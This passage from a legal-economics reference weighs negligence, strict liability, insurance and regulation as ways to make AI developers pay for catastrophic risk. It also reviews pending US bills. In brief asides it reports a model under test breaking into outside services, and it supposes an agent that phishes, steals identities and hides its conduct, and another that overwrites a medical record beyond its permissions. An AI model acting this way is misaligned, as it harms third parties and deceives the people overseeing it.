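In a 1984 article on catastrophic injuries, Landes and Posner considered the more direct solution of letting people claim for a risk before it causes harm, and other scholars have made similar proposals. Everyone exposed to the risk of catastrophe because the monitor was missing would recover the value of that exposure, for a total of $100 million a year. The developer would pay this in addition to the $10 million for ordinary injuries, and so would pay for exactly the harm that the monitor would prevent.

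In theory, this solves several of the problems with near-miss damages. It doesn't require a near miss or a multiplier, and it works even when h is zero. A developer could owe $60 million for failing to protect its weights even if no one had stolen them yet. It might also avoid the difficulty in *Philip Morris*, because the people at risk would be suing for their own exposure.

Negligence requires actual damage, so to award damages for risk, courts would have to treat the risk itself as a loss. Nobody would sue for 30 cents, so the claim would need a class action on behalf of the whole country or a public official to bring it. Damages for risk seem better suited to toxic substances. A worker who has breathed asbestos faces a substantial personal risk of disease, and a doctor can identify the exposure. People exposed to the risk of an AI catastrophe may never learn that a developer left out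 a monitor if no accident reveals it.

Without an accident, the court would also lack the evidence that Weil thinks makes juries better placed than regulators. Weil compares AI with climate change. A tax works well there because the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide is relatively easy to estimate, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emission. Weil thinks the risk from an AI developer's decisions is hard to measure beforehand, but many injuries can be traced to a particular system. That is a good reason to wait for an injury if small injuries usually come before catastrophes.

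Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run instead of waiting for juries to make the calculation. The fee would be based on estimates of catastrophic risk from a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves.

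## Would strict liability, insurance or safety regulation do better?

Strict liability would make a developer pay for the harm its systems cause even if it was careful, whereas negligence makes it pay only if it was careless. Weil favours strict liability alongside near-miss damages. American courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, which can hurt neighbours despite reasonable precautions.

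Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposed adding advanced AI to the list of ultrahazardous activities after an OpenAI model under test broke into at least four outside services. Porcaro reasons that no safeguard can fully remove the danger to other people's computers. But courts have usually reserved the category for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, and Porcaro admits that stolen data does not fit it easily. The clinic patient would not have that problem, because the patient was physically hurt. Courts also consider how common an activity is, and *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that dangerous capabilities will spread to so many models that the category will fit AI less and less well. A legislature could impose strict liability even if AI does not fit the category.

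### What strict liability would change

Strict liability would not make the developer in the running example spend more on the monitor. The monitor would save the developer $10 million a year in damages, just as under negligence with exact causation, so the developer would still buy an $8 million monitor but not a $25 million one.

Strict liability helps more when carelessness is hard to prove. If half of the people the monitor would have protected fail to prove that the developer was careless, expected damages under negligence fall to $5 million, and the developer skips even the $8 million monitor. Under strict liability, they would not need to prove carelessness. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. On its own, the agent chooses to send phishing emails and steal identities, and it hides what it has done.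 The user is innocent, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, would make the developer liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort if done by a human, and neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

Ramakrishnan would help the same victims without abandoning negligence. If a model malfunctioned, for instance by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. It would probably count as a malfunction if an agent exceeded its permissions and overwrote a medical record. The developer could still argue to the jury that it had been careful.

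Weil also wants developers to look for precautions that nobody has invented yet, but thinks negligence gives them little reason to, because reasonable care requires only well-established safety practices. Suppose research costing $12 million a year would let the developer prevent another $15 million of the $30 million of harm that remains with the monitor in place. No court would call the developer careless for failing to make a discovery, so under negligence the research saves it nothing. Under strict liability, the developer would gain $3 million a year from the research. These figures are this reference's own and cover only ordinary harm. Research that reduced only the tail risk would still earn the developer nothing, unless courts also awarded something like near-miss damages.

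Strict liability can discourage useful work too. Ramakrishnan considers a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Publishing it would help some attackers but might help defenders more. As an invented example, suppose publication enables $20 million of attacks, prevents $50 million of others and earns the developer $10 million. Society would gain $40 million, but a strictly liable developer would lose $10 million, so it would keep the model to itself. Under negligence, a jury could find that publishing was reasonable. Weil answers that governments should reward such benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes, while still holding developers liable for the harm. That would work if officials could tell which models deserve a subsidy, which seems about as hard as the jury's decision.

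Some scholars would use strict liability only for certain harms. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* sketches a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, with fixed benefits for victims and no state tort claims for the harms it covers. The scheme would pay people like the clinic patient more reliably. But abolishing their tort claims would presumably also abolish punitive damages, which are the main way courts can make defendants pay for tail risk in an ordinary case.

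### Can releasing a model be negligent in itself?

Even with the monitor, the developer's agents do $30 million of harm a year, but Weil doubts that courts applying negligence law would ask whether the developer should be running them at all. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects an equally narrow inquiry for AI. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil goes further, arguing that negligence has "no purchase" on behaviour that science cannot yet predict or prevent.

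Ramakrishnan thinks this misstates the law. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about cricket, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Judges sometimes refuse to let a jury find a whole activity negligent, and few would let one find a driver negligent for taking a prettier route to the shops. But social norms accept that kind of risk from driving, and Ramakrishnan does not think they accept the release of a model that may do serious harm in ways its maker cannot predict. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developer that had defended such a case by calling its model's behaviour unpredictable. Each had claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

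Ramakrishnan seems right about the doctrine, but the test from the drug case is hard to meet, because a model that millions of people find useful will rarely be too harmful for all of them.

By this reference's reasoning, a finding that the release was careless would also change the damages. If the careless act was running unmonitored agents at all, it was a but-for cause of all $40 million of ordinary harm, and D would rise from $10 million to $40 million. The developer would then buy a $25 million monitor to avoid those damages, if the monitor made the release reasonable. The patient's lawyers would do better to argue that the release was careless than that the failure to install a monitor was. The developer would reply that it could lawfully have run the same agents with a monitor, so the court should consider only the harm the monitor would have prevented.

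### Care when a disaster would bankrupt the developer

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability gives worse incentives than negligence for the largest disasters. In one example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release may let it avoid liability altogether. Negligence keeps this advantage even if courts award damages only for the harm that carelessness added, because the careless choice adds $4 trillion, far more than the developer owns.

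The advantage is less certain for precautions that make a disaster less likely without making it smaller. In Ramakrishnan's second example, a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in damage can choose among three safety regimes. The costs and risks come from Ramakrishnan, and the totals are this reference's own calculations.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's total under strict liability | Society's total |
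|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is far better for society. The developer adds the cost of each regime to the expected loss of its own $5 billion, whereas the total for society includes the expected loss of the whole $200 billion.

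Under negligence in the standard model, the developer's choice depends on which regime the courts require. If they require the advanced regime, complying costs $50 million and ends the developer's liability, while staying with the basic regime costs $60 million, so the developer complies. If they require the comprehensive regime, complying costs $200 million, so the developer stays with the basic regime for $60 million.

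The Hand formula requires the comprehensive regime, because moving to it from the advanced regime costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected loss. But the developer adopts only the basic regime if a court correctly requires the comprehensive one, though it would adopt the advanced regime if the court required only that. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the higher regimes. On these figures, the incentive is large enough only for the advanced one. The developer would adopt the comprehensive regime only if it had more than $30 billion in assets under negligence, or more than $37.5 billion under strict liability.

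Ramakrishnan adds that the incentive depends on how closely verdicts follow reductions in risk. Lenient juries could help. If the law required the comprehensive regime but juries excused the advanced one more than 60% of the time, the developer would choose the advanced regime.

Causation is a bigger problem. The advanced regime cuts the risk from 1% under the basic regime to 0.5%, so it prevents only half of the disasters. After a disaster, the victims could show only a 50% chance that the advanced regime would have prevented it, and courts normally require more than 50%. The next table assumes that the law requires the advanced regime.

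| How courts treat causation | Developer's total with the basic regime | Total with the advanced regime | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careless developer pays for any disaster | $60 million | $50 million | Advanced |
| They can identify the preventable disasters | $35 million | $50 million | Basic |
| They cannot, and require more than a 50% chance | $10 million | $50 million | Basic |
| They cannot, and award proportional damages | $60 million | $50 million | Advanced |

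This is why Visscher doubts that negligence has any advantage over strict liability when injurers cannot pay. If courts apply causation exactly, the advanced regime saves the developer 0.5% of $5 billion, or $25 million, under either rule. But it costs $40 million more than the basic regime, so the developer refuses it under both rules. Visscher adds that negligence may even do worse than strict liability if spending on care uses up money that could have gone to victims.

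Proportional damages make Ramakrishnan's argument hold in this example. Half of $200 billion is $100 billion, twenty times the developer's assets, so the developer would lose everything after any disaster, as in the standard model.

Courts might also relax the rules of proof. Ramakrishnan cites *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a ship's captain chose not to search for a crew member who had fallen overboard. Nobody had seen the man for more than five hours, so it was doubtful that a search would have saved him, but the court ordered full damages. Judges are often lenient about causation when the carelessness is clear, and Ramakrishnan expects victims of AI to benefit from this. A court would have strong reason to be lenient after a $200 billion disaster, but this would affect the choice of regime only if the developer expected it years earlier.

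### Charging for the catastrophe through insurance

Advocates of strict liability often take insurance for granted. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld describes the mainstream theory, in which companies bear the full cost of injuries and rely on liability policies to compensate victims, and thinks it biases the analysis in favour of strict liability. Insurance is attractive for tail risk for a different reason, which is that an insurer that has promised to pay for a catastrophe must price that risk every year, before anyone is hurt.

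If the monitor cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, it reduces the expected claims on a $10 billion policy by $1 million a year. An insurer that knew this could lower the premium by the same amount. The table adds that discount to the $10 million that the monitor saves in ordinary damages with exact causation. This calculation is the reference's own, and it assumes that the victims of a catastrophe could sue, the loss would exhaust the policy, and the developer would pay nothing beyond it.

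| Cover for a catastrophe | Yearly discount for having the monitor | Most the developer would pay for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $30,000 | $10.03 million |
| $10 billion | $1 million | $11 million |
| $150 billion | $15 million | $25 million |
| $500 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| $1 trillion | $100 million | $110 million |

The first row matches the highest reported figure for OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks. The second is about the most that insurance policies tend to cover, according to Weil's interview with AXRP. Neither amount of cover would lead the developer to buy the $25 million monitor. An insurer could go beyond discounts and refuse to cover a developer without a monitor, but the insurer can't lose more than the policy limit. With a $10 billion limit, the monitor saves the insurer $1 million a year in expected claims, so the insurer has little reason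 to insist on a $60 million one. Insurers usually charge more than the expected loss for rare and enormous claims, which would somewhat strengthen the incentive to install a monitor.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for the company's mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can make customers pay part of each loss, charge riskier customers higher premiums, inspect safety practices and refuse claims after gross negligence. They sometimes pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Critics have collected cases in which insurers instead charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

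Trout expects insurance to reduce harm most for catastrophic accidents whose victims are not the company's customers. Customers can punish a dangerous product by leaving, so insurance adds less when they are the ones at risk. Other victims can't do this, and people are worst at judging rare disasters. Trout gives other reasons why AI developers may take too little care, including competition for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that also benefits rivals. An insurer under less competitive pressure could correct some of this.

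Trout notes that existing policies typically exclude the catastrophic risks in question, and Allen described insurers as retreating from AI. Trout therefore wants a law requiring the few leading developers to carry insurance that covers only catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, a single specialised insurer that they own together. A developer could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers only its own risks, because no outside money would be at stake. In a mutual, each developer could lose money if a rival caused a disaster, so it would have a reason to demand that the rival take care. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

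Weil proposes a similar requirement, with the amount of cover rising as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. A developer that could not find an affordable policy, or persuade investors to put up enough capital instead, could not deploy the model. Requiring $500 billion of cover would therefore amount to a ban if the market could not supply it. A $10 billion requirement would hardly affect the decision about the monitor, though it would ensure that victims of smaller disasters were paid.

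The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plant operators to buy insurance but capped their liability, so the public bore any loss above the cap. Weil rejects this approach for AI because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, but leaves open whether it suited nuclear power, where regulators at least know how to make plants safe. A cap affects the developer in the same way as a policy limit in the table. If liability is capped at $10 billion, the monitor reduces the developer's expected catastrophic liability by only $1 million a year, however rich the developer is.

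### Safety rules for companies that cannot pay

A regulator can require the monitor regardless of what the developer would owe after a disaster. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell argued that liability alone leads to too little care when injurers cannot pay for the harm or victims may not sue. Safety rules avoid both problems because a regulator can enforce them before any harm occurs. But a regulator usually knows less than a company does about the dangers of the company's activity, so it tends to set the same rule for companies that pose different risks. Shavell concluded that liability and regulation often work best together. The regulator sets a minimum standard, lower than it would choose if liability did not exist, and the prospect of liability leads the more dangerous companies to take more care than the standard requires.

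Suppose a regulator is considering whether to require every developer to install the $60 million monitor. The monitor prevents $110 million of expected harm a year at dangerous developers and $10 million at the rest, but the regulator can't tell them apart. The rule gains society $50 million for each dangerous developer and wastes $50 million on each of the others, so it is worthwhile only if more than half are dangerous. If the monitor cost $25 million, the threshold would fall to 15%. On this reference's own illustrative figures, a cautious regulator would require the cheaper monitor and leave the expensive one to liability. But liability won't lead developers to install the expensive one, because they pay nothing for the catastrophe. The case for setting a low minimum and relying on liability for the rest is therefore much weaker when most of the harm is tail risk.

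That applies especially to protecting model weights, which prevents almost no ordinary harm. Even Weil, who wants liability at the centre of AI policy, accepts that developers may be unable to keep out a hostile state's hackers. Weil would allow some security rules for the most advanced models, along with government help.

For most other precautions, Weil expects rules to do worse than liability. Agencies understand the technology less well than the companies do, so some rules will be too strict and others too lax. A company that complies with a rule also has little reason to do more. Weil adds that legislators must agree on how serious a risk is before they regulate it, whereas liability adjusts to the injuries that occur. This is an advantage for ordinary harm, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened, because a jury awarding near-miss damages would, like legislators, need an estimate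 of the risk.

Ramakrishnan thinks no version of tort law will be enough. Liability can discourage companies from looking for danger, and it can also make a company in trouble more reckless. A developer that has caused one disaster and expects to lose everything in court might race to build a more profitable model, since another disaster could hardly make its position worse. Ramakrishnan therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

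A rule also needs a penalty larger than the saving from breaking it. With exact causation, the developer saves $50 million a year by skipping the $60 million monitor and paying its ordinary claims. If inspectors caught half of such violations, the fine would have to exceed $100 million. The regulator can calculate that fine without knowing the size of the catastrophe, and although it is large, a leading developer could pay it.

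### What the law requires now

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophic misuse of their models, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Both also cover harm that a model causes on its own. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The mass failure of agents in the running example could meet that definition.

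As enacted in 2025, SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the announced penalties were up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

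Neither law requires a developer to buy a monitor. A developer that promised one in its published safety plan and then left it out could face a $1 million penalty in California, but would save $50 million a year. The disclosures may matter more in private lawsuits. The clinic patient could use a developer's published plan to show that the company had foreseen the catastrophe and knew of a precaution against it.

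Ramakrishnan suggests ways for legislatures to strengthen liability. A developer that loses a tort case could owe extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had neglected a precaution that a comparable developer used. They could afford only a tiny part of a $1 trillion loss, but they would have a strong personal reason to approve the monitor if a competitor already had one.

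### Bills that would add or remove liability

Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026) proposes a bill for legislatures to adopt. It would make developers strictly liable if their models cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Like SB 53, the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would miss a dangerous model trained with less. Developers that publish their weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model. Contracts that shift the liability to smaller companies would be void.

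The bill would work best for disasters costing between $1 billion and perhaps $100 billion, which the richest developers could pay for. It would do less about a $1 trillion catastrophe. By having the monitor, a developer with $131 billion, roughly the cash that Anthropic reported in October, would save $13.1 million a year in expected catastrophic liability and $10 million in ordinary claims. The total of $23.1 million is slightly less than the monitor's $25 million price.

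The Future of Life Institute would count harm either per event or over any 12 months. A widely used chatbot might therefore reach 100 deaths through separate incidents, so the bill would cover some ordinary harm. The clinic patient would probably still have to prove negligence, because the developer in that case causes only $40 million of harm a year.

An Illinois bill would instead free developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). Developers could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that the exemption would cover incidents that kill or seriously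 injure at least 100 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI backed the bill, saying that it would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

The bill was still in a Senate committee in April 2026, and experts told Munis it was unlikely to pass. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said liability for highly dangerous activities does not typically depend on a company's state of mind. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", since developers would get near-total protection in exchange for very little.

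The shield would not affect the clinic patient's $400,000 claim, but it could weaken the argument for breach. If a statute said that developers are not liable for catastrophes caused by mere carelessness, a developer could argue, in line with Porat's alignment principle, that the court should also ignore those catastrophes when deciding whether the monitor was worth buying. A court that agreed would no longer require the $25 million monitor. The shield would also remove liability for disasters that a rich developer could pay for. For example, a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000 now saves such a developer $20 million a year in expected liability, but would save it nothing under the shield.

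The CLAIM Act, a draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan, would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The clinic patient is a third party, so the Act might bring the damages the developer actually pays closer to the $10 million it already legally owes, but it would not by itself add the harm from a catastrophe to those damages. Several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that others misuse or that go rogue, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

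Other proposals would have a regulator enforce due care. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The government could then question a developer about weak protection of its model weights even if no plaintiff had been hurt. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic drafted a federal bill that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The catastrophe in the running example is easily large enough, but officials would have to decide whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of it counts as a threat.

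Several of these plans would also restrict state law. The Senate draft would override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A bipartisan House draft would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and for three years it would bar state laws aimed at the development of AI models (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Negligence is also state law, but it does not single out AI. If Congress overrode only statutes written for AI, the clinic patient could still sue. If courts read the override as covering negligence claims against developers, D would fall to zero, and the federal rules would have to protect people from wrong doses as well as catastrophes.
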